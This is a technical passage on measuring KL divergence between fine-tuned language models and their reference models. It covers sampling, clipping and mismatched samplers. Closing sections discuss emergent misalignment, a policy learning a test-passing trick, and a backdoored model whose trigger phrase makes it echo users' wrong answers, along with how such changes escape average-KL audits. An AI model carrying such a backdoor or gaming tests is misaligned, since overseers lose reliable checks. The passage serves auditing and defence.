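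Ten percent precision may be unnecessary when K is used only to bound how common a behaviour can become. If K is 0.02 nats, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses can rise to at most 0.3 percent. If the estimate of 0.02 comes from only 100 responses, its standard error is also 0.02, and the one-sided 95 percent upper limit under the normal model is 0.053 nats. That raises the bound on the behaviour's rate to 0.7 percent, which may be good enough. Using 10,000 responses matters more when comparing two policies whose divergences are both small.

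### A response too rare to sample

The rule m = 200/K fails when a few rare responses have enormous log-ratios. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like its reference model except that, once in 10,000 responses, it writes a particular string to which the reference model gives a probability of e^(−200). The log-ratio of that string is 200 − ln(10,000), or about 191. The KL is

$$0.0001 \times 191 - 0.0001 \approx 0.019 \text{ nats}$$

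where the small subtraction comes from the other responses, each of which has become slightly less likely.

A sample of 1,000 responses misses the string about 90 percent of the time, since 0.9999^1000 is 0.905. The k1 estimate is then −0.0001, and its calculated standard error is zero because every log-ratio in the sample is the same. If the string appears once, the estimate is 0.19, ten times the true value of 0.019, so no sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true value.

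The rule gives a sample size of about 10,500 responses. But the true variance of the log-ratio is 3.6, almost 100 times the 2K used in the rule, so a 10 percent standard error requires about a million responses, enough to see the string 100 times.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has the same problem. Suppose the string has 20 tokens, the reference model gives each a probability of e^(−10), and the policy always finishes the string once it has begun. On an ordinary response, the exact next-token KL captures only the policy's slightly higher probability of beginning the string, which adds 0.00002 nats. The rest of the divergence is at later positions in the string, which the estimator reaches only if the policy writes it.

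A larger sample of 30,000 responses would have a 95 percent chance of containing the string at least once, and anyone looking through the log-ratios would immediately notice a value of 191.

A more accurate KL value would reveal much less. Even the exact figure, 0.019 nats, looks harmless. KL alone can't distinguish a rare and extreme change from a common change of style. For example, a policy that began its answers with "Sure" 60 percent of the time instead of 50 would have a KL of 0.020.

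The binary-KL inequality still holds in this example. At a true KL of 0.019 nats, a behaviour with a reference probability of e^(−200) can occur at most once in 10,000 responses, which is how often the policy writes the string. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would still produce the string about 100 times a day. Someone who needs to know whether the string ever appears has to search for it directly.

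### Why a sample gives no upper limit by itself

A budget argument needs an upper limit on K. Calculating one from the sample requires assumptions about the policy, because log-ratios have no upper bound.

If the reference model's probability for the rare string in the example were e^(−20,000) instead of e^(−200), the KL would be 2 nats, though the policy would still write the string only once in 10,000 responses. A fixed string of 2,000 tokens could easily be that unlikely under the reference model. At e^(−200,000), the KL would be 20 nats. In every case, 90 percent of samples of 1,000 responses don't contain the string and so show no divergence. An upper limit on the KL computed from such a sample would have to be infinite to be valid for all these cases. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses the same construction, a variable that is nearly always zero and otherwise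 huge, to prove that no method can reliably bound a mean without assumptions.

The general result is the Bahadur–Savage theorem of 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it for values that are unbounded in both directions: any confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length. The proof mixes a tiny probability of an extreme value into an arbitrary distribution, which can move the mean to any value while hardly changing what a sample is likely to contain.

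Lower limits are easier to construct than upper limits. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) gives valid lower limits on the mean of any independent, nonnegative observations, without assuming anything about how large they can get. Values from the Rao-Blackwellized estimator meet these conditions. A developer or auditor could therefore use these limits to show that a policy has exceeded a KL budget, but not that it has stayed within one.

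In practice, every log-ratio has a ceiling, because software gives each token some positive probability and developers cap response length, but the ceiling is too high to be useful. If the reference model gives every token a probability of at least e^(−30) and responses stop at 1,000 tokens, a log-ratio can reach 30,000. If none of 1,000 sampled responses has a log-ratio above zero, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.3 percent of the policy's responses do. But if that 0.3 percent had log-ratios of 30,000, they would contribute 90 nats to the KL.

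The alternative is to assume a limit on how widely the log-ratios vary. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that some such limit must be set in advance. For example, if the variance is at most 4, Cantelli's inequality gives a 95 percent upper limit 4.4 standard errors above the estimate, or 0.28 nats with 1,000 responses. However, the sample can't confirm the assumption. In the original rare-string example, the true variance is 3.6, but 90 percent of samples have zero variance.

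The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that the average is close to normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a KL averaged over prompts, each prompt counts as one data point, so 50 prompts with 100 responses each give only 50 data points, which is too few.

### What clipping does to the estimate

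Clipping is one way to obtain a guaranteed interval. The developer chooses a threshold τ and replaces every log-ratio above τ with τ and every one below −τ with −τ. Tang, Chen and He study this practice because developers clip the KL penalty to keep training stable. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average of the clipped log-ratios differs from its true average by at most

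$$2\tau\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right)$$

The bound requires no assumption about extreme log-ratios because clipping removes them. Its width is proportional to the clipping threshold τ, so a tight interval requires either a low threshold or a very large sample.

The guarantee covers the clipped average, which can be far from the KL. The table shows how many prompts are needed for an interval of ± 0.2 nats at 95 percent confidence, with one response per prompt. It also shows the clipped average for the rare string, where the true KL is 0.019.

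| Threshold τ (nats) | Prompts needed for ± 0.2 nats | Clipped average when the true KL is 0.019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 350,000 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 2.2 million | 0.005 |
| 200 | 35 million | 0.019 |

If the reference model gave the string a probability of e^(−20,000) and the true KL were 2 nats, the average clipped at a threshold of 50 would still be 0.005. Tang, Chen and He emphasise that sampling more prompts or responses does not eliminate this error. It depends only on how often the policy produces log-ratios that exceed the threshold, and by how much.

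Clipping nearly always errs in the dangerous direction, making the divergence look smaller than it is. Clipping at the top can lower the average by any amount, but clipping at the bottom can raise it by at most e^(−τ), which is 0.007 nats at a threshold of τ = 5. This bound holds because the ratio w, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, averages at most 1 over the policy's responses, so log-ratios below −t occur with probability at most e^(−t). A clipped average therefore yields another valid lower limit on K, but no upper limit.

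Tang, Chen and He also suggest a threshold for training that balances the two kinds of error. With 1,000 prompts and one response each, their rule clips about 19 percent of the log-ratios. Clipping that many may suit a training objective, but it would make a reported KL too low even for a well-behaved policy. If the log-ratios were normally distributed with a mean of 6.76 nats, the clipped average would be about 0.4 nats below the true KL.

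Clipping also appears in code that measures divergence after training. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), which compares a base model with a deployed version of it, clips each whole-response log-ratio to between −50 and 50 before taking its exponential, to prevent numerical overflow. A KL average doesn't need the exponential, so developers can use unclipped log-ratios for the KL even if they clip them for other calculations. If they do clip the log-ratios in the KL, they should report the threshold and the fraction of responses that reached it.

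That fraction can be more useful than the KL itself. Let q be the probability that a response from the policy has a log-ratio above τ. For any behaviour with probability e under the reference model and p under the policy,

$$p \;\le\; e \cdot \exp(\tau) + q$$

The first term covers responses with log-ratios up to τ, which the policy makes at most exp(τ) times more likely than the reference model does. The second covers all the others, however extreme. Since q is a proportion, a sample gives an assumption-free upper limit on it. The developer must choose τ before looking at the sample.

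Suppose the log-ratios are normally distributed with a KL of 2 nats, and the threshold τ is 8. About 13 of 10,000 independent responses would have log-ratios above τ, which puts q below 0.21 percent with 95 percent confidence. For a one-in-a-million behaviour the first term is 0.30 percent, so p is at most about 0.5 percent. The binary-KL inequality gives a limit of 18 percent at 2 nats, even when K is known exactly, because it has to hold for every distribution of log-ratios with that average. A developer who can compute a KL already has the numbers needed to calculate the tighter limit.

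### Measuring KL without log-probabilities

A known result seems to imply that measuring a large KL takes impractically many samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider someone who knows one distribution completely but can only draw samples from the other. Here, that means someone who can calculate the policy's probabilities but has only N responses from the reference model. They prove that a lower bound on the policy's KL that is reliable for all distributions can exceed ln N only with small probability. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the required number of samples grows exponentially with the divergence. Establishing a KL of 20 nats would take about 485 million responses.

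The proof uses an altered reference model that copies the policy with probability 1/N and otherwise behaves like the original. The policy is never more than N times as likely as the altered model to give any response, so its KL from that model is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N responses from the altered model include none copied from the policy, and they then look exactly like responses from the original. A method that never overstates the KL for the altered model must therefore also report no more than ln N for the original.

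*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) extends this kind of argument from lower limits to whole confidence intervals. It shows that intervals calculated from samples alone usually have a minimum width, which grows with the divergences involved and shrinks no faster than one over the number of samples.

Developers who hold both models, however, can compute the reference model's probability for any response. To tell the original reference model from the altered one, they could score a response from the policy under each. At a KL of 20 nats, the original typically gives the response about e^(−20) times the policy's probability, while the altered model gives it at least 1/N times the policy's probability. By the 200/K rule, 10 responses are enough to estimate a KL of 20 nats with a 10 percent standard error, provided the log-ratios are roughly normal.

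McAllester and Stratos's result does apply to outsiders who can query a closed model but can't see its probabilities. An outsider with 10,000 responses from a closed reference model could not establish a KL above 9.2 nats without further assumptions, even with the policy's weights. To show that a policy had exceeded a 10-nat budget, the outsider would need the developer to release the reference model's log-probabilities for a set of the policy's responses.

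## Checking that the samples come from the policy being measured

Every estimator and standard error so far assumes that the policy being measured generated the responses. In practice, they may come from the policy under altered sampling settings, from an older copy of it, or from software that computes slightly different probabilities. A larger sample does not reduce the resulting error, which can make the estimate small or even negative when the true divergence is large.

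### What the average log-ratio measures on other samples

Let m be the distribution that produced the responses. The log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) equals ln(m/π_ref) − ln(m/π), and averaging both parts over m gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi)$$

If m is the policy, the second term is zero and the first is the KL we want. Otherwise, the k1 average is the difference between two divergences, and it is negative whenever m is closer to the reference model than to the policy. If the reference model generated the responses, the average is minus the forward KL.

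So if the k1 average is clearly negative, and the sample is too large for chance to explain it, the samples or the probabilities are wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows a training run in which the k1 estimate fell far below zero as the policy drifted. The cause there may be inaccurate probabilities rather than mismatched samples, because diffusion language models only approximate the probability of a response.

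A positive average can also be wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same identity with the sign reversed in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, which studies a student model that trains on its own responses while a teacher model scores each token. When they added random noise to the weights of the student copy that generates the responses, the average log-ratio of student to teacher was 0.071 nats per token at a low noise level and 0.090 at a higher one. The student, teacher and prefixes were the same both times, so the true divergence did not change.

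### Why k3 hides the fault

k3 is non-negative for every response, whichever model wrote it. The table returns to the two biased coins from the discussion of estimators, but now the flips come from the reference model, which is a fair coin.

| Policy | True KL (nats) | k1 average | k3 average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55/45 | 0.0050 | −0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| 90/10 | 0.37 | −0.51 | 1.27 |

For the 90/10 policy, the KL is 0.37 and the forward KL is 0.51, so the k3 average of 1.27 matches neither. PyTorch's documentation warns that on tokens from any source other than the policy being measured, the k3 average is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

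For the 55/45 policy, k3 is almost right even though every sample came from the wrong coin. When log-ratios are small, k3 is close to half the squared log-ratio, and the average of that quantity changes little if the samples come from a nearby distribution. Per-token k3 can therefore still be roughly accurate when the mismatch is slight, but readers can't tell from the value alone whether it was.

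The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can't be negative either, but prefixes from the wrong model still distort it. In the earlier refusal example, they made the sum 0.53 nats instead of 0.61.

Logging k1 and k3 together can reveal mismatched samples with little extra computation. The difference k3 − k1 equals w − 1, which averages zero or less when the policy wrote the responses. If the k3 average stays above the k1 average by more than sampling noise, this suggests that the samples are mismatched, even if both averages are positive. In the table, the gaps are 0.01 and 1.78 nats. The two averages can also agree when the samples are mismatched, because errors can cancel.

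### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Developers often change how a model picks tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling does the same with the k most likely tokens. If the program that scores the responses still uses the full distributions, the samples don't come from the policy being measured.

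Suppose that training has made token C, which opens an unusual kind of reply, eight times more likely.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Policy with top-p of 0.9 | Log-ratio of policy to reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.543 | −0.095 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.457 | −0.047 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 2.079 |

The true KL at this position is

$$0.50(-0.095) + 0.42(-0.047) + 0.08(2.079) = 0.099 \text{ nats}$$

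A and B together have a probability of 0.92, so top-p sampling never picks C. The k1 average becomes

$$0.543(-0.095) + 0.457(-0.047) = -0.073 \text{ nats}$$

The identity gives the same number. The truncated distribution is 0.010 nats from the reference model and −ln 0.92 = 0.083 nats from the policy, and 0.010 − 0.083 = −0.073.

The k3 average is 0.003 nats, which makes the policy look as if it has hardly changed. Over 100 such positions, the true KL is 9.9 nats, while the k1 estimate is −7.3 and the k3 estimate is 0.3. If the KL were 0.3 nats, the binary-KL inequality would limit a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model to a probability of about 3 percent under the policy. At the true KL, the limit is 76 percent.

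Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the policy is a 90/10 coin and the reference model is a fair one, a temperature of 0.6 raises the k1 average from the true KL of 0.37 nats to 0.53. If training has made the policy less certain, the average falls instead. For a 60/40 policy and a 90/10 reference model, the true KL is 0.31 nats, but the average is 0.20 at a temperature of 0.6 and −0.41 if the program always takes the most likely token.

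Saved benchmark transcripts are therefore a poor source of samples. Tang and colleagues trained on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.0 but ran their benchmarks at 0.6. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored a small reasoning model on competition problems at its recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. To compare probabilities, they generated new responses at a temperature of 1.0 without top-p. Samples for measuring the KL of the full policy should be generated the same way, with top-k also turned off.

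If a product runs with top-p, however, the truncated distribution is the policy that people use. Its KL from the reference model is the average of ln(m/π_ref), where m is calculated from the rescaled probabilities. In the example this is 0.010 nats per position. A KL measured for the full policy does not apply to the product, because a top-p of 0.9 can multiply a token's probability by up to 1/0.9, and so the probability of a 100-token response by up to about 38,000.

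The reference model must also run with the settings used to measure e. If those included top-p, the KL may be infinite, because the policy may keep a token to which the truncated reference model assigns zero probability. DeepSeek-V3.2 handles a related problem in training by recording which tokens the truncation kept and applying the same restriction to the current policy.

### Minimum lengths and suppressed end tokens

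Some generation settings block the end-of-response token until the response reaches a minimum length, or ignore the token altogether. The samples then leave out any divergence that comes from stopping early.

Suppose the policy ends its response with probability 0.1 at every position, the reference model ends it with probability 0.01, and the two otherwise agree. The policy's responses last 10 positions on average, and each position contributes 0.144 nats on average, so the KL is 1.44 nats. Now suppose the sampling software prevents the policy from stopping at the first 20 positions. Each forced continuation has a log-ratio of ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.095, and the 20 together add up to −1.91. The rest of the response adds 1.44 on average, as before, so the k1 average is −0.46 nats.

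A minimum length of one token would prevent the empty replies that produced the divergence in Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher. Developers can avoid this by turning the minimum length off for the measurement. If the product uses a minimum length, the developer should instead set the end token's probability to zero at the same positions when scoring the policy, and rescale the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one.

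### Responses from an older copy

When a training program uses one batch of responses for several updates, every update after the first relies on responses from an earlier version of the policy.

The Gaussian example used earlier for changing reference models shows the size of the error. Put the reference curve's mean at 0, the policy's at d and the sampler's at s. The identity gives s²/2 − (s − d)²/2, and dividing by the true KL, d²/2, leaves

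$$\frac{\text{reading}}{\text{true KL}} = \frac{2s}{d} - 1$$

If the older copy has covered 90 percent of the distance from the reference model to the policy, the reading is 80 percent of the true KL. The reading is zero at half the distance and negative below that.

The copy of R1-Zero used for sampling was never more than 15 updates old, but it could still cause large errors just after the developers replaced the reference model. If each replacement coincided with a new batch, as those intervals allow, the next 15 updates used responses written by the new reference model. The k1 values logged at those steps would have estimated minus the forward KL. If the policy moved steadily, the error just before the next replacement would have been at most 7.5 percent.

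A k1 curve that drops within each batch, or dips below zero after every reset, suggests that the samples don't come from the policy being measured. A developer can avoid this mismatch by recording the KL before the first update on each batch, when the sampler and the policy still have the same weights.

Some systems let generation run ahead of training to save time. On a 7-billion-parameter student, Yu and colleagues found an average divergence between sampler and student of 0.0028 nats per token when the sampler's weights could fall up to eight versions behind, compared with 0.0008 when they were up to date. Other methods generate responses once, from the untrained student, and reuse them throughout training. After 100 and 200 training steps, the untrained student was 0.082 nats per token from the trained one. Using those stored responses to measure how far the student had moved from its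 starting point would give a k1 estimate of about −0.082.

### Two engines with the same weights

Large training runs generally use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses and another, the training engine, to compute updates. Even with the same weights and text, the two give slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently.

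Qi, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. BF16 can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between, while FP16, an older 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.001 in that range. Small differences accumulate over a response, so the gap between the engines' whole-response log-probabilities grew with length. The gap was about 24 times smaller in FP16. However, FP16 has a narrow range, which could cause overflows in very large models.

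Tang and colleagues kept most of their trillion-parameter model in BF16 but used 32-bit numbers to compute the attention weights and the final token probabilities, both of which involve exponentials. They report that this closed the gap between their engines. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is worse in such models because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts.

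Yu and colleagues measured these gaps as a KL, averaging the log of the ratio of the sampler's probability to the probability from a second scoring of the same tokens. The last column of the table shows their figures multiplied by 7,538, the mean number of tokens per response in their experiments.

| How the 7-billion-parameter student's responses were generated | Nats per token | Nats over 7,538 tokens |
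| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard BF16 engine, scored again by the same engine | 0.0006 | 4 |
| Standard BF16 engine, scored by the training engine | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 8-bit numbers, except in the first and last layers | 0.0099 | 75 |
| 8-bit numbers in every layer | 0.64 | 4,800 |

These gaps are not small compared with the KL values that matter in a budget argument. Keeping a 6,368-token response within 2 nats requires a mean of about 0.0003 nats per token, less than half the gap between two ordinary engines. Llama 2 could lose nearly all its refusals at about 0.01 nats per token, which is also the gap when most layers use 8-bit numbers. Yu and colleagues' student was 0.097 nats per token from its teacher before training and 0.048 after. The number of bits alone does not reliably predict the gap, since using 8-bit numbers in every layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a gap of only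 about 0.01.

How much of the gap between the training and inference engines enters the reported KL depends on which engine computes the log-probabilities. If the training engine scores both the policy and the reference model, the identity applies with the inference engine as m. Rounding errors unrelated to what the policy learned then add about equally to both terms and largely cancel. In the Gaussian model, the error is at most 2√(KD), where K is the true KL and D is the gap between the engines. With K at 0.01 and D at 0.0008 nats per token, the limit is 0.0057. The error reaches this limit only if rounding shifts the probabilities in the same direction as training did.

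A worse mistake is to take the policy's log-probabilities from the inference engine and the reference model's from the training engine. The whole difference between the two engines then counts as divergence, so a policy that had not been fine-tuned would show a KL of 6 nats over 7,538 tokens.

A developer can catch this by measuring the reference model against itself before training, since any result other than zero comes from the software. For the final measurement, it is best to run both models in the engine that will serve the product and compute both sets of log-probabilities the same way. Qi, Liu and colleagues similarly point out that training improves the model's performance in the training engine, while users get its outputs from the inference engine.

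The test needs to be repeated after training because the gap can change. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the numerical part of the gap stays roughly constant, while the part due to old weights grows with each update. In unstable runs, however, Qi, Liu and colleagues found that the gap widened before training collapsed, until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave the same tokens a probability near 0. In Tang and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, an uncorrected run collapsed within about 800 steps as the gap grew.

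### Importance weights

When new samples are unavailable, a developer can reweight the old ones. Multiplying each response's contribution by π/m, its importance weight, turns an average over m into an average over the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{m(y \mid x)}\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

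The right side is the KL. The equation holds only if m can produce everything the policy can, so reweighting cannot correct for the token that top-p sampling removed in the earlier example.

A response's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound and a few responses end up with nearly all the weight. If the sampler and the policy differ by D nats over a response, the normal model used earlier for log-ratios implies that it takes about e^(2D) weighted responses to match one sampled from the policy. For the standard engine's gap of 0.0008 nats per token, that is 1.6 responses at a length of 300 tokens and about 170,000 at 7,538 tokens. Yu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10^27 responses at the lowest noise level they tested.

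Developers often reduce this noise by capping the weights or discarding responses whose weight exceeds a threshold. Qi, Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 3. Either choice is risky for a KL estimate. If the policy has become 1,000 times more likely than its older copy to write a response, a cap of 3 leaves out most of that change, and such responses often have the largest log-ratios.

Another option is to weight each token by its own ratio. Yao and colleagues proposed capped per-token weights in 2025 to correct training updates for the gap between engines. These weights are much less noisy, but they correct only for how each token was chosen, not for which prefixes the sampler reached. Qi, Liu and colleagues found that runs with this correction lasted longer than uncorrected ones but still collapsed. Runs that weighted whole responses and discarded those with extreme weights stayed stable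 but learned slowly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 applies per-token weights to the KL penalty. It multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\,\big(\ell_t + w_t - 1\big)$$

Here ℓ_t and w_t are the log-ratio and the inverse ratio for a single token. When the token comes from the old policy, that policy's probability cancels, and the average is the exact next-token KL.

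The correction matters most for tokens that training has almost eliminated. In the earlier example, training cut the refusal token's probability from 50 to 0.1 percent, and the true KL is 0.685 nats. If the old policy still gives that token 50 percent, half of the old samples contain it. k3 is 493 for each of those samples and 0.19 for each of the others, so its uncorrected average is about 246 nats. The correction multiplies the 493 by 0.002 and the 0.19 by 1.998, which brings the average to 0.685 nats.

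The prefixes still come from the old policy, so summing the corrected values over a response gives a biased estimate of the whole-response KL. Shah and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate would require whole-response weights, which are noisy, and that common implementations use per-token weights or none. A few updates change the prefixes very little, so the correction suits a training penalty. For a KL reported after training, drawing new responses from the final policy is simpler and needs no weights.

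## Checking which prompts the average covers

Every log-ratio belongs to one prompt, but a training report usually gives one KL value for thousands of prompts. That value is an average over a prompt set, and unless the report names another set, it is usually the training prompts, because the training program already has responses to them. If prompts come from a distribution D, and K_x is the whole-response KL on prompt x, the reported value estimates

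$$\bar{K} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[K_x\right]$$

### One prompt in a hundred

Suppose the KL is 1 nat on 99 percent of prompts and 200 nats on the other 1 percent. These might be requests in one programming language, for which the policy has learned a trick that passes the tests. The average is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 200 = 2.99 \text{ nats}$$

although no prompt has a KL anywhere near 3. On the ordinary prompts, 1 nat holds a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 9.5 percent. On the rare prompts, the inequality permits any behaviour that the reference model shows with a probability above e^(−200). A service that answers a million prompts a day would receive 10,000 of the rare ones.

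A test set without the rare prompts gives an average KL of 1 nat, however many responses the developer samples. A random draw of 100 prompts from the right distribution still has a 37 percent chance of including no rare ones. About 300 prompts are needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

### What an average establishes

The binary-KL inequality still holds when p, e and K are all averages over D, so an average KL can support a budget argument about averages. This follows from applying the inequality to prompt–response pairs, with each pair treated as a single item. Both models receive prompts from D, so the prompt's probability cancels in the log-ratio, and the KL between the two distributions over pairs equals the average KL. Convexity also gives this result, because the binary KL at the average p and e is at most the average of the binary KLs on single prompts, each of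 which is at most that prompt's K_x.

With an average KL of 2.99 nats and an average e of one in a million, the behaviour's average probability under the policy is at most 26 percent. A developer who knows the KL on each prompt can calculate a tighter limit. If e is one in a million on every prompt, the limit is 9.5 percent on the ordinary prompts and 100 percent on the rare ones, for an average of about 10 percent. Under either limit, the policy may show the behaviour every time on the rare prompts.

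Both averages must come from the same prompts. If a developer measures e on harmful requests and K on mathematics problems, the inequality does not apply.

By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with a KL of t nats or more is at most the average KL divided by t. If the average is 3 nats, for example, at most 3 percent of prompts can have a KL of 100 nats or more. If 4 percent did, they would add at least 4 nats to the average, and the other prompts couldn't lower it because KL is never negative.

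This limit is weak at the KL values that matter for rare behaviours. If the reference model produces a behaviour in one of every million responses to a prompt, a KL of 13.8 nats on that prompt allows the fine-tuned model to produce it every time. An average KL of 3 nats allows up to 22 percent of prompts to reach that level. For this argument to guarantee that no more than one prompt in 10,000 reaches it, the average would have to be 0.0014 nats or less.

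The average KL measured on D also limits the average for some other mixes of prompts. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in D, the average KL in deployment is at most c times the measured one. When the rare prompts in the example rise from 1 to 10 percent, c is 10 and the limit is 29.9 nats, while the actual average is 20.9. If deployment includes a kind of prompt that never occurs in D, no finite c exists. The reported KL would be zero for a policy that matched its reference model exactly on every prompt in D and behaved completely differently on all others.

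Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, doesn't have this gap. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that its KL from the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n on every prompt, and therefore on average over any set of prompts. For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats. It follows from how the procedure selects responses, so it holds without measurement, but there is no comparable guarantee for a policy with retrained weights.

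### Separating prompts from policy

Tang, Chen and He, whose February 2026 analysis of clipped log-ratios came up earlier, separate a change of prompts from a change of policy in a bound on a related quantity. Developers often train a reward model on labelled responses that the reference model wrote to one set of prompts. In deployment, the policy writes the responses and the prompts may differ. The bound limits how far the average learned reward can then be from the average true reward. It multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error on the labelled data by a coefficient that is at most the product of two factors:

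$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_{\mathrm{label}}}\left[\left(\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\right)^2\right]} \qquad\quad C_{\mathrm{pol}} = \sup_{x} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts in deployment, ρ_label is the distribution of the labelled prompts, and "sup" means the largest value over the labelled prompts.

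The prompt factor grows as the labelled data cover deployment prompts less well. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 10 percent of deployment prompts. If it makes up 1 percent of the labelled data, the factor is 1.35. If it makes up 0.01 percent, the factor is about 10. If the labelled data contain no such prompts, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The policy factor depends on the worst prompt, so it can't be calculated from an average KL. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the factor is at least e^(K/2), where K is the KL on any one labelled prompt. If a single labelled prompt has a KL of 200 nats, the factor is at least e^100, however rarely that prompt occurs.

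The bound concerns errors in the reward and does not predict the KL on new prompts, but separating out the prompt factor is still useful when judging a KL report. That factor contains no policy term, so measuring KL more accurately cannot reduce it. The developer needs separate evidence that the prompt set covers deployment.

### Divergence on prompts unlike the training data

*TuneShift-KD* (2026) is a method for transferring what one model learned in fine-tuning to another. It relies on the expectation that narrow training changes a model mainly on the prompts it was trained for, so the KL between the base and fine-tuned models should be small on prompts irrelevant to the fine-tuning task.

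Whether the KL from the base model is small depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics alone, then measured this KL on mathematics problems and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The figures compare token distributions, so they are probably per-token averages.

| Training on mathematics only | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | IFEval score (69.2 before training) |
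| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 0.372 | 0.283 | 41.4 |

The KL on the instruction prompts was less than a quarter of the KL on mathematics after reinforcement learning, but three quarters of it after fine-tuning on examples. A reader therefore can't estimate the KL on other prompts by multiplying a mathematics figure by a fixed ratio.

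One of the paper's test prompts asked for a resignation email. In the reinforcement-learning model's response, 14 tokens had a different rank among possible next tokens than they did under the base model. The response from a model fine-tuned on examples had 158 such tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in working through a math problem.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives a broader comparison of 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median KL was 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type. Fine-tuned models stay recognisably close to their base models by this measure, but the median still adds up to about 280 nats over 1,000 bytes of text.

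Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far from the training data. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) uses four narrow datasets known to cause this, covering code, law, medicine and security, and tests the resulting models on general questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so an average over general questions could hide the worst ones too. They also found that they could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activations on the test questions beforehand. That might help developers decide which prompts to measure.

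### Backdoors

A backdoor is the extreme case, in which training changes a model's behaviour only when the prompt contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The trained model gives the user's wrong answer on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88 percent of questions correctly, the same as a model with no backdoor.

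These rates put a lower limit on the KL. Suppose the reference is the model without a backdoor, and it follows the wrong suggestion at most 12 percent of the time, with or without the phrase. By the binary-KL inequality, raising that rate to 99 percent requires a KL of at least 2.0 nats on prompts containing the phrase. If those prompts have a KL of 2 nats and make up one in a million of the test set, they add 0.000002 nats to the average, and a test set without the phrase could show no divergence at all.

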